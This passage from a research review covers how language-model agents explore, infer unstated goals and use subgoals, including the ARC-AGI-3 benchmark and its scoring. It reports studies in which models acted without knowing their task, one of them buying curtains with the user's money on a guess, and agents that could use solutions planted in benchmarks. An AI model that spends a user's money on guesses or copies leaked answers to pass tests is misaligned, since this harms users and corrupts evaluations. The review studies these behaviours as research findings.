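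Subgoals helped much less in a task where a robot arm had to pick up a cube and move it. Barbeau and colleagues compared their planner with a network that imitated the demonstrated actions without subgoals or planning. In Kingdom, the network succeeded on 30% of the ten-step tasks, compared with 84% for the planner. In the cube task, at the longest distance, the network succeeded 40% of the time and the planner 11%. Perfect subgoals raised the planner's score only to 20%, probably because it couldn't predict well what would happen when the arm gripped the cube. The planner already had information about where the cube had to go, so better intermediate positions could help little.

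### A useless key

An agent can pursue a wrong subgoal that nobody gave it. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, in grid worlds where it could see the whole grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still reached the goal in 99% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. 75% of its moves off the shortest route were towards the key.

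Another grid in the same study had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in an identical grid without the key. The key clearly attracted the agent, but it may not have made the agent fail more often, because a difference of about four percentage points may well be chance.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. Another possible cause is the prompt, which explained the rules for keys and doors and included the sentence "You must pick up the key before you can open the door", even for grids without a door. An agent that took this as an instruction would fetch the key every time. The researchers would have to repeat the test without that sentence to tell the two explanations apart.

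The prompt stated that the model needed the key, so its perfect score with the locked door shows that it could carry out a subgoal, but not whether it could discover one.

### Does a hint give away the solution?

The main objection to experiments of this kind is that a hint often reveals part of the solution as well as the aim, so the agent may score higher simply because it has less to work out.

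The Infocom booklets give methods as well as subgoals. At the dam in *Zork I*, the hints are to activate the control panel, which is a subgoal, and to turn a bolt with the wrench, which is a method. The hints for *Wishbringer* also include a warning that the player can't unlock a certain gate and should leave by another one, which saves a search for a key that is out of reach.

Infocom arranged the hints for each puzzle from vague to explicit so that players could read only as much as they needed, but the models got the full text at once. GPT-5's gain of 32 points is therefore the combined effect of aims, methods and warnings, and a plain list of subgoals would probably have helped it less. Subtasks in a security problem can also contain hints. If a subtask requires the agent to identify the function that fails to check the length of its input, the agent learns what kind of flaw to look for.

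A stated subgoal can help even if it reveals none of the method. In the house, the hint "Find the lantern first, then the key" contains none of the twelve actions, but with it a blind agent needs only 768 attempts. An agent that knew the first four actions but couldn't recognise the key would still need 4⁸ = 65,536 attempts. It would have to know eight of the twelve actions to beat the agent that knew only the two milestones.

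The TextCraft experiment separates the effect of stating an aim from the effect of giving away the solution better than the text adventures do. The agent sees the recipes whether or not it has subgoals, so the subgoals don't have to explain how to make anything. They do indicate which recipes matter, which is a large part of the difficulty. The manager saw example solutions only for other tasks. The experiment also shows that dividing a task into parts isn't enough by itself. An agent given subgoals with the wrong item names still worked through them one at a time, but it did much worse than the agent with no subgoals.

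In the fixed-list test, by contrast, the subgoals came directly from a solution to the same task. This was the biggest leak in the experiment, yet the employee completed only 24% of tasks.

In Kingdom, the perfect subgoals reveal the route because they come from the shortest path to the goal. The planner works out the predicted subgoals from the instruction and the current view, so they don't give the route away. At ten steps, the planner reached 84% with predicted subgoals and 98% with perfect ones. Most of the benefit at that distance therefore didn't depend on revealing the route, although the planner needed thousands of demonstrations of other journeys to learn which subgoals are useful.

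Neither system is a large language model reading hints in a prompt, and the experiments with language models don't separate aims from methods. The text adventures would be a good place to test the two separately. Researchers could sort the entries in each booklet into those that name a goal and those that explain how to achieve it, and give a model only one kind at a time. Another condition could replace the hints with a notice whenever the model passes a checkpoint. That would show how much the model gains from recognising progress without being told in advance what to aim for.

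## How do language models explore when nobody tells them what to look for?

An agent without hints has to work out what it is trying to achieve, which observations matter and when it has searched enough. Three research groups tested these abilities in 2026. One deleted the task from the agent's prompt, another left a finished solution where the agent would see it, and a third gave agents a limited number of queries to find the best of many hidden solutions.

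### Acting without a task

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), Liu, Lin and colleagues collected 400 situations from partway through real attempts at text-based tasks: household chores in ALFWorld, science experiments in ScienceWorld and online shopping in WebShop. The researchers replaced the task description with "xxxx" but left in the earlier actions and their results. Five models then chose what to do next, ten times per situation. The instructions let them either act or ask the user a question.

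Each cell below gives the share of responses in which the model acted, followed by the share in which it asked about the task. The few remaining responses were empty or unreadable.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% / 18.7% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 94.6% / 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% / 22.5% | 41.9% / 56.7% | 96.0% / 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% / 10.7% | 92.3% / 6.1% | 92.6% / 0.4% |
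| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% / 8.1% | 91.8% / 6.1% | 99.2% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% / 1.1% | 91.6% / 3.5% | 92.1% / 0.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, asked about the task in most ScienceWorld responses but hardly ever in WebShop. ScienceWorld has a built-in command that displays the task, and Liu and colleagues counted using it as asking, which may partly explain why two of the models asked much more often in ScienceWorld.

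Whether a model acted depended heavily on whether the situation suggested an obvious next step. For an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, the obvious step is to open the safe, whereas an agent that has only picked up the phone still has to choose where to take it. The obvious step isn't necessarily right, since the user may have wanted the phone in a drawer. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when there was an obvious next step and in 28.9% when there was an open choice. The figures were 60.2% and 1.8% in ScienceWorld, and 100% and 89.2% in WebShop, where the obvious step was to buy a product after choosing all its options.

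Some models acknowledged that the task was missing but acted anyway. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the user's goal wasn't stated, inferred from its own earlier selection of grey curtains that the user probably wanted grey, and bought them.

That inference is fairly reasonable, because the earlier actions came from attempts in which the task was visible, so they contain evidence about the goal. But the model should have asked the user instead of spending the user's money on a guess.

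Liu and colleagues also ran complete attempts in which they damaged the task description instead of removing it. The results show when an agent can succeed by guessing. In ALFWorld, they shortened "put a kettle in the shelf" to "kettle shelf". GPT-5.6 Sol never asked for clarification and still succeeded in 90.0% of attempts, compared with 94.7% with the full description. In ScienceWorld, they removed details that the agent could not guess, such as which of two boxes to choose after measuring a melting point. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%, although it could have obtained the full description by asking a relevant question. It asked nothing in 59 of the 62 attempts that it failed but had completed with the full description.

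One possible cause is training on recorded solutions. If the next action is usually predictable from the situation, a model can learn to predict it without checking the task. Liu and colleagues trained seven open models on such recordings, then replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong. In 20 of 21 combinations of model and environment, the model repeated the wrong action more often than before training. The largest rise was from 6% to 55%, for Ministral-8B in ALFWorld.

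They also tested a remedy. During training, they compared how well the model predicted a recorded response when given the right task and when given a similar but different one, and added a penalty whenever the gap fell below its starting size. This raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%, averaged over the three environments. Using randomly chosen tasks for the comparison brought almost no gain, perhaps because the model could already detect that the response didn't fit those tasks. They tested the remedy only on fairly small models and didn't measure whether it made the models ask more often when the task was missing.

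### Seeing a solution without using it

An agent that knows its task can still overlook something that would help. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting complete solutions in three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench and in SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as sending messages through simulated apps, it was available through an added command, described in the help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

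The first figure in each cell is the share of runs in which the agent read text containing the solution. The second is the share in which the agent used the solution, for example by opening the file or running the command.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.2% / 37.1% | 98.2% / 17.4% | 97.5% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6% / 49.9% | 53.4% / 5.9% | 100% / 0.3% |
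| Command A, trained further on command-line tasks | 79.7% / 50.3% | 93.9% / 14.8% | 90.8% / 6.3% |

The planted solutions therefore had a limited effect on scores. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, improved from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench Verified.

Engländer and colleagues use the term "environmental curiosity" for the ability to recognise and investigate observations that are unexpected but relevant. An agent sees any text in its context, but to treat that text as relevant, it has to connect it to the goal and reconsider its plan. In one AppWorld run, GPT-OSS-120B had to message some friends. It listed the available apps, including one called "solution", but it was looking for the app its plan required and went straight on to the phone app to find the contacts.

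An agent might also ignore a planted solution on purpose, because it looks like a trap or because copying an answer seems dishonest. To check, the researchers had a language model classify what agents wrote in the three turns after they saw a solution and didn't use it. It found no cases where an agent suspected a trap, and at most 4.9% where an agent said it preferred to solve the task itself. On SWE-Bench Verified, about 97% of these GPT-OSS-120B runs contained no mention of the solution. This suggests that the agents more likely overlooked the solutions than avoided them deliberately, but it doesn't rule out deliberate avoidance, because a model's written reasoning can omit some of what influences it.

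A clearer file name didn't help. In one set of SWE-Bench runs, the file was called "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md". GPT-OSS-120B saw the name in 94.8% of runs but used the file in 7.0%.

Instructions to explore helped somewhat. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B used the solution in 23% of runs with a basic prompt. A prompt that required the agent to investigate every file it discovered before starting the task raised this to 37%, the figure in the table, so in most runs the agent didn't fully follow that instruction. When the researchers interrupted the agent as soon as it saw the file and asked it to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant, the figure rose to 53%. When they told it to find and run the file, it did so in 95% of runs, so it was able to use the solution but often didn't unless told to.

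More reasoning also helped on Terminal-Bench, where GPT-OSS-120B used the solution in 11% of runs at low reasoning effort and 37% at high effort. In AppWorld, the model almost never used the solution at any setting.

The evidence is mixed on whether an agent's use of planted solutions predicts how well it does on ordinary tasks. The prompt that led GPT-OSS-120B to use the most solutions also gave the best results on the unmodified Terminal-Bench, 44.5% compared with 40.0% for the basic prompt. But on SWE-Bench Verified, a file-editing tool made agents more successful and less likely to use the solution. An agent with a good routine for familiar work may have little need to explore, and this would become a problem only when the routine fails.

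Planted solutions test what an agent does with information it has already seen, but in other failures the agent never looks at what it needs. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failed runs in ALFWorld and 30 in AppWorld, and found that the agent had acted without gathering the necessary information in 8 of the ALFWorld runs and 11 of the AppWorld runs. Some agents found the right note or document but didn't open it, and instead wrote a program based on a guess about its format.

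### Settling too early

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied when agents stop looking for better solutions. They told the agent to find the highest score it could within a fixed number of queries, but didn't tell it what a good solution looked like or where to find one. Each of the three tasks contains traps, which are mediocre solutions that look promising early on.

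In one of the tasks, TreeSearch, the agent searches a branching map of 772 points, each with a hidden value. The agent can see how the points connect and knows that neighbouring values never differ by more than 4. It starts at a central point worth 0, and each query reveals the value of one point next to a point it has already revealed. Its score is the highest value it finds, up to a maximum of 45.

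Six branches lead away from the start, and each soon splits into five long chains. Three of the branches are traps, which start at 2 points, rise by 1 per step to 8, and then gain only one point every four steps, so even the far end is worth about 16. A good branch starts lower, at 1, but rises by 4 per step and reaches 45 after eleven steps.

A careful agent can solve this with 22 queries. It uses six on the first point of each branch and six on the next point along. By then it has seen a good branch jump from 1 to 5, the largest rise the rules allow, and it reaches the end of that chain with ten more queries. An agent that follows a trap chain to the end uses about 41 queries.

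JafariRaviz and colleagues compared language models with a simple program for each task. In TreeSearch, the program picks its next point at random, favouring points that follow on from high values, but it can always jump back to another branch. In HillSearch, the agent must find the top of a tall, narrow peak in a curve with several lower hills. In MaxSatSearch, it must set 15 on/off switches, and two thirds of the score depends on having four particular switches right at the same time.

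The table gives the average result with 48 queries, as a share of the maximum.

| Agent | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 97% | 96% | 84% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 72% | 63% | 78% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 77% | 64% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 58% | 54% | 66% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 91% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 71% | 45% |

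None of the ten model configurations beat the simple program on any of the three tasks. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5 mini. In the individual attempts the researchers examined, Qwen2.5-7B usually followed a branch to the end once it had entered it. In HillSearch, it made a few widely spaced queries and then spent most of its remaining queries near a low hill.

The comparison favours the programs in one respect, because the people who wrote them also designed the traps. But the programs didn't depend on finely tuned settings, and the TreeSearch program beat every model over a wide range of settings. The table covers a single instance of each task. On 50 random instances of TreeSearch, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66% and the program 92%. A larger limitation is that the researchers never ran the full GPT-5 with more than minimal reasoning, so we can infer little from its results about how it would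 perform with more.

Two changes improved the models' results. The first was to divide the 48 queries among several separate attempts and keep the best result. Four attempts of 12 queries each raised GPT-5's result in TreeSearch from 63% to 94%, although in principle a single well-planned attempt could make all the same queries and do at least as well.

The layout of the map explains most of that gain. Twelve queries are just enough to reach the end of a good chain. If each attempt follows one randomly chosen branch, the chance that at least one of four attempts picks a good branch is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. The separate attempts prevented the model from spending its whole budget on one branch, which could produce most of the gain without making the model any better at judging branches.

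The length of each attempt also matters. Splitting 36 queries into four attempts of nine limits the value to 33, or 73% of the maximum. GPT-5 scored 65% with that split and 93% with three attempts of 12. Someone facing an unfamiliar environment wouldn't know in advance which length to choose.

The second change was to periodically replace the record of past queries with a summary. When JafariRaviz and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with four summaries, the model's result rose from 71% to 82% in TreeSearch, from 33% to 52% in HillSearch and from 45% to 66% in MaxSatSearch. The summaries contained no new facts about the environment, but the one for HillSearch listed the gaps the agent hadn't explored, and the one for TreeSearch advised it to consider switching to another part of the map. Each also described the earlier queries as the work of a previous agent. The gain may therefore come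 from the shorter record, the advice or the invitation to criticise someone else's work, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

Agents can also stop too soon when exploring is all they have to do. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026, *Look Before You Leap*) asked agents to gather as much useful information as they could in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, with no other task and up to 100 steps. They scored each agent by the share of important places, objects and possible actions it discovered. Agents trained only to complete tasks often stopped early or kept returning to the same few things. When the researchers rewarded discovery in some of the training rollouts, the agents explored more widely and then did better on tasks in the same environments.

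### Evidence from newer models

Of the three main experiments, only the one with the missing task included a model as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the other two on newer models, so their percentages may well be out of date.

The closest evidence comes from *ExplorationBench* (2026), which tested how well ten leading systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, learn rules that contradict what they already know. In one half of the benchmark, a system receives a partly false manual for a small programming language. For example, the language makes an undocumented change to every whole number, so a command to print 100 prints 127. The system has four rounds to write test programs and see what they do. It then has to solve 70 new problems without running any code.

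Claude Opus 5 scored 3.8% before exploring and 89.0% afterwards in the best of its three runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from 11.0% to 88.1%. When systems had the same number of turns but couldn't see what their programs did, they scored between 0.5% and 11.0%, so the gains came from the experiments. These systems can notice unexpected results and learn from them. But the benchmark sets aside time for exploration, whereas the agents that overlooked a planted solution were working on another task. The benchmark results therefore don't show whether newer models would investigate something surprising without a prompt to explore.

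The results also varied widely between runs. Claude Opus 5 scored 49.0% in its worst run, and Gemini 3.8 Flash ranged from 6.2% to 79.0%. In 6 of the 30 runs across all systems, the final score was at least three points below an earlier one, so further exploration sometimes made the results worse. Even when a system had correctly stated every rule a problem required, it solved the problem only 73.4% of the time. Some of those failures were probably ordinary programming errors, since Claude Opus 5 scored only 85.2% when it received all the rules at the start.

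Two benchmarks from October 2026 suggest that how agents explore matters more than how much they explore. *AdaExploreBench* tests agents in environments that change over time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made about 24 times as many exploratory queries as the much older Llama-3.1-8B, but across the models tested, more queries didn't reliably lead to better results. *Learn2Play Bench* compared agents with people over repeated attempts in unfamiliar environments. People varied their strategies more between attempts, while agents more often reused one that had already worked.

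## How do agents fare in ARC-AGI-3, where no win condition is stated?

Unlike in most of those experiments, the agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to work out what it is supposed to achieve by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark, a set of 135 small puzzle games, in March 2026. The best model at the time scored 0.5%, and by November one had scored 100%.

### Games without instructions

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes games that each show a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. The game changes only when the agent acts, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

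The official prompt states that the goal is to win, but doesn't state the win condition. Players see only coloured shapes when they start ls20, ft09 or vc33, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes what they have to do in these three games. In ls20, they carry a symbol across a map, transform it until it matches a target, and deliver it. In ft09, they reproduce a pattern. In vc33, they change the volumes of several objects until the levels match set heights.

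The designers also removed most of the clues that help people guess what a game is about. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, such as keys or flowers, and no colour conventions, such as green for "go". The designers keep the games' informal names secret because a name could hint at the goal. An agent therefore can't use knowledge such as that a key opens a chest. It has to rely on more basic expectations, such as that objects persist, collide and fall, or that some of them chase others.

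The foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and kept only the games that at least two of them completed in full on their first encounter. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game passed this test, not that a typical person can finish all of them.

The games form three sets, and scores on one set don't carry over to another. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation tests companies' models on 55 semi-private games and reserves another 55, the fully private set, for its competition. Both private sets are harder than the public set and mostly use different mechanics. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public set and 7.78% on the semi-private set, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A high public score can also mean very little, since the foundation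 has published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

### Completed levels as a sparse reward

Each game has a series of levels, and the clearest sign of success is moving to the next one. The agent receives no reward for partial progress within a level. A single level is therefore similar to the house with neither a goal nor a score, though over a whole game the level number works more like a score.

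Completing a level is a rare signal even for people who finish the games. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public games. In the games they finished, players took about 137,000 actions to complete 1,057 levels, or about one level per 130 actions.

Two features make the reward more useful than its rarity suggests. The agent keeps the levels it has completed, so a mistake on level 4 doesn't send it back to level 1. The levels also get harder in a deliberate order, starting with an easy tutorial that introduces the basic interaction and later combining ideas from earlier levels. Unlike finding the lantern in the house, which taught the agent nothing about how to find the key, completing the first level in ARC-AGI-3 gives the agent an example of a win, from which it can guess what the next level requires.

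But the agent can draw the wrong lesson from that example. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays from two models of spring 2026. In the game ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The belief was false, but the level could be cleared despite it, and clearing the level strengthened the belief. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines. Opus 4.7 instead clicked on each target to "fill" it and never recovered.

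### How far luck can get an agent

Some of the games in the 2025 preview were easy to beat by trying things at random. The winner of the preview competition, StochasticGoose, used a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen and then tried those. It completed 18 levels but used about 256,000 actions. In the game vc33, it made nearly 350 fruitless clicks before it learned which parts of the screen responded.

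For the full benchmark, the foundation tested the games with programs that acted at random and required that they beat no level after the tutorial within a million steps. It also mapped the states a player could reach in a level and used the map to calculate the chance of a random win, or an upper limit on it. It accepted a chance of at most 1 in 10,000.

The ARC Prize Foundation allows tutorial levels to be won by luck. A player acting at random has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of the game ls20, somewhat lower than the chance of finding the lantern in the house.

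These checks are better at ruling out blind luck than at ruling out systematic search. The mapping program that Rudakov and colleagues built did much better than random play on the preview games. The scoring is the main obstacle to that kind of search because it penalizes extra actions.

### How the scoring works

The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent took compared with people. If *h* is the human count and *a* is the agent's, the level score is

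*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

The human count comes from the median player among those who completed the level. If an even number of people completed it, the foundation uses the slower of the two in the middle. For a level that takes people 10 actions, the formula gives:

| Agent's actions | Agent's efficiency compared with people | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |
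| 50 | 20% | 4% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |

Squaring the ratio makes inefficiency costly. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people earns a quarter of the points, not half.

The last row can't occur in official tests of frontier models, because the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human count on a level. An agent that finishes exactly at the cut-off scores 4%. The foundation introduced the cut-off to save money, since a full evaluation can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible because levels finished that slowly add so little to the score.

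That reasoning holds for a single level but not necessarily for a whole game. Suppose an agent takes six times as many actions as people on the first of five levels while it works out the goal, then matches people on the other four. Without the cut-off, it would score 93.5%. If the cut-off ends the game, the agent scores zero because it never reaches the second level. An agent that has to discover the win condition may well do most of its exploring at the start, so the rule could hide some ability to learn.

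Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the game's score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. An agent that completes only the first three at human speed scores 6/15, or 40%. The overall score is the average over all games. An agent can also earn slightly more than full marks on a level by beating people, which offsets slower play elsewhere, but the total for a game can't exceed the share for the levels it has completed. (The formula allows up to 132% for a level, while the foundation's text gives a maximum of 115%.)

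The foundation required at least six levels per game, and the weights make the first level of a six-level game worth 1/21 of that game's score, or just under 5%. An agent that cleared this tutorial level at human speed in one game out of ten, and cleared no other levels, would therefore score about 0.5% overall.

An agent can also score higher while completing fewer levels. In the preview competition, which used an early version of the scoring, the program from Rudakov's team completed 12 levels in about 278,000 actions and scored 3.64%. An entry that included a language model completed 5 levels in about 12,000 actions and scored 8.04%.

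Because reasoning doesn't count as an action, the score measures how much trial and error the agent needs in the environment, not how much it searches in total.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize runs models in two harnesses, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's own reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Neither gives the model any information about the win condition. They differ in what the model can retain, which has a large effect on scores.

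The table shows selected scores on the semi-private set. The foundation began to publish Provider Adapter results alongside the Standard ones in September.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
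| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The three other models tested at launch scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. The dates and several of the later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model but not the harness used. The 97.7% listed for Fable 5.2 presumably comes from the Provider Adapter, because the model's Standard score is lower.

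As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 62.7% on the same harness where Sol scored 7.8%. That is an eightfold rise in about two months, with no more information about the goal. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

The foundation announced its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, while Fable 5.2 led in the Standard harness. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Competition entries run offline under strict computing limits and are tested on the fully private games, so their scores shouldn't be ranked with those of the frontier models. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

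Self-reported scores on the public games rose earlier than verified semi-private scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several systems from July 2026 with scores between 99% and 100%, when the best verified semi-private score was 30%. Most of these systems add a specialised harness to an existing model. Zeng's team reported 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. If Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, they ran Fable 5 on it and kept the better score, which favoured a high result.

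Many smaller or cheaper models still score close to zero. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 but 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark where the solver infers a rule from worked examples. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar gap in July, scoring 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Being good at finding rules in examples is evidently not enough when the agent has to produce the evidence itself, although the games also demand more memory and planning.

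### How Astra played

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares how many actions the model and people took on each level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need substantially more exploration than people, even when the systems succeeded. It now finds that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics.

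The human players in this comparison were playing for the first time and had no notepad, and the foundation didn't select them for skill. Astra's run cost about $315 per game, while the players received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. But Astra didn't need to be told the win condition to find it in few actions.

Reasoning effort made little difference with the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including no reasoning. In the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort.

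Astra's notes record its world model in a shorthand that it made up as it played. In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls to lengthen and shorten coloured mechanisms. One of Astra's notes lists each control's effect and grid position. Another contains the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is in effect an ordered list of subgoals that Astra wrote for itself. The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, and the others for the length each mechanism should have after the step. In another game, wa30, Astra kept track of the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything.

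In a separate test, the foundation gave Astra a harness that also let it write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. These runs measure the model and its tools together, and the people in the foundation's tests had no such tools.

ARC Prize considers Astra's result a milestone but doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence. Every ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules and a definite way to win. The agent isn't told the win condition, but it knows that one exists, which isn't true of many open-ended tasks.

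### How players work out the goal

Action counts don't show when a player realised what the goal was, or what they believed before that. Liu, Warrier and their team tried to find out by having people talk as they played. They told participants that they would have to infer each game's goal. If a player fell silent for about ten seconds, a reminder appeared on the screen. The dataset contains 144 completed games from 64 people and 250 attempts by language models at the same 25 public games.

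Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the purpose of each stretch of play, based on what the player said or wrote and what happened on the screen. One of the researchers checked 30 of these classifications and agreed with all of them. The figures for models come from 119 successful attempts in three specialised harnesses, none of which was Astra's.

| Purpose of the action | People | Successful models |
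|---|---|---|
| To reach a goal or subgoal | 47.2% | 57.1% |
| To gather information | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| Both | 28.4% | 30.5% |

About 15% of the human actions fall outside these three categories. Without these, people and models divided their actions similarly, with 11% of human actions and 12% of model actions taken purely for information. Both groups mostly pursued a goal they weren't sure of and learned from the result, rather than exploring first and playing afterwards. In the game cn04, for example, a participant tried to connect some shapes to "try and see what happens". The attempt would make progress if the guess was right, and would teach them something about how the shapes fit together if it was wrong.

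People and models each used about half of their information-seeking actions to test a specific hypothesis. People used another 41% to explore something unfamiliar without a hypothesis, compared with 11% for models. The true difference may be smaller, because 36% of the models' information-seeking actions mixed several purposes.

Liu and colleagues also counted how often a player's words showed that they hadn't yet worked out a level's goal. They found 57 cases in the 144 human games and 83 in the 119 successful model attempts. The models had at least one candidate goal in mind in 79 of their 83 cases, and people in 36 of their 57. In the game ar25, a Claude model wrote that it didn't know the goal, considered aligning a shape with a target or fitting it into a template, then used the game's responses to find out which condition won.

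Having a few candidates makes the search for a goal much easier, as it did in the house. However, the difference between 79 of 83 and 36 of 57 may be partly because models write their guesses down, while people don't voice every thought.

Failed attempts to reach a known goal were far more common than uncertainty about the goal. People made 1,002 such attempts and models made 822, and both groups recovered from about nine in ten. These counts aren't directly comparable with the 57 and 83 cases of uncertainty, because a long period of uncertainty about one goal counts only once. Still, they suggest that successful players had more trouble reaching goals than identifying them. Liu and colleagues could tell when a player had understood all the main mechanics in only a minority of levels. In those levels, people needed another 95 actions on average to finish after that point, and models in harnesses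 needed 49.

These figures come from games that the players finished, so they leave out anyone who never found the goal. The spring 2026 replays include some such cases. In cn04, Opus 4.7 had discovered by its 23rd action that it could rotate a shape and put it in place, but it believed that whole shapes had to overlap. It then followed false signs of progress in the top row of the screen and scored zero. One participant in the think-aloud study was unsure how the shapes in cn04 should fit together. That person kept testing arrangements and reported understanding the goal only after completing the level.

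Prior knowledge both helped and misled players. Successful models recognised 7% to 11% of a game's mechanics before seeing them in action, depending on the system, compared with 4% for people. Both groups drew analogies with familiar games in about a quarter of their attempts. One agent used Lights Out, a puzzle about switching off a grid of lights, to interpret ft09 and finished the game. A person playing bp35 took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work.

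The models of spring 2026 were worse at dropping such ideas. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as the bat-and-ball game Breakout and scored zero. ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 tended to fail in opposite ways, although ARC Prize had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode to see its reasoning. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and acted on it even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including correct ones, but had trouble choosing between them. In ka59, it correctly identified the two target outlines and the second character it could switch to, but never made a plan that used them.

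## Was the missing goal what held agents back in ARC-AGI-3?

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* lists the unstated objective among the benchmark's most significant hurdles. GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100% without being told the goal, so an agent can succeed without a stated goal. The missing goal may still be why the early models failed, since Astra may simply be better at working out goals.

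An agent could also fail because it misreads the screen, forgets what it has learned, misunderstands how the game works or plans badly. In ls20, the symbol-matching game, each cause would produce a different failure and could be tested with a different change.

| Explanation | What would go wrong in ls20 | What to change to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | The agent can change the symbol but doesn't know that it has to match the target | State the win condition |
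| Perception | The agent doesn't notice a wall, or a change in the symbol | Show the same screen in another form |
| Memory | The agent works out what a tile does, then forgets | Keep more of the record |
| World modelling | The agent sees the symbol change but doesn't connect this with the tile | State the rules |
| Planning | The agent knows the rules and the goal but takes a poor route | Provide a search tool |

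The effects of poor memory and poor goal inference are hard to separate. An agent that forgets its theory of the goal has to infer the goal again, so a better memory would raise its score even if goal inference were the hard part.

### Memory

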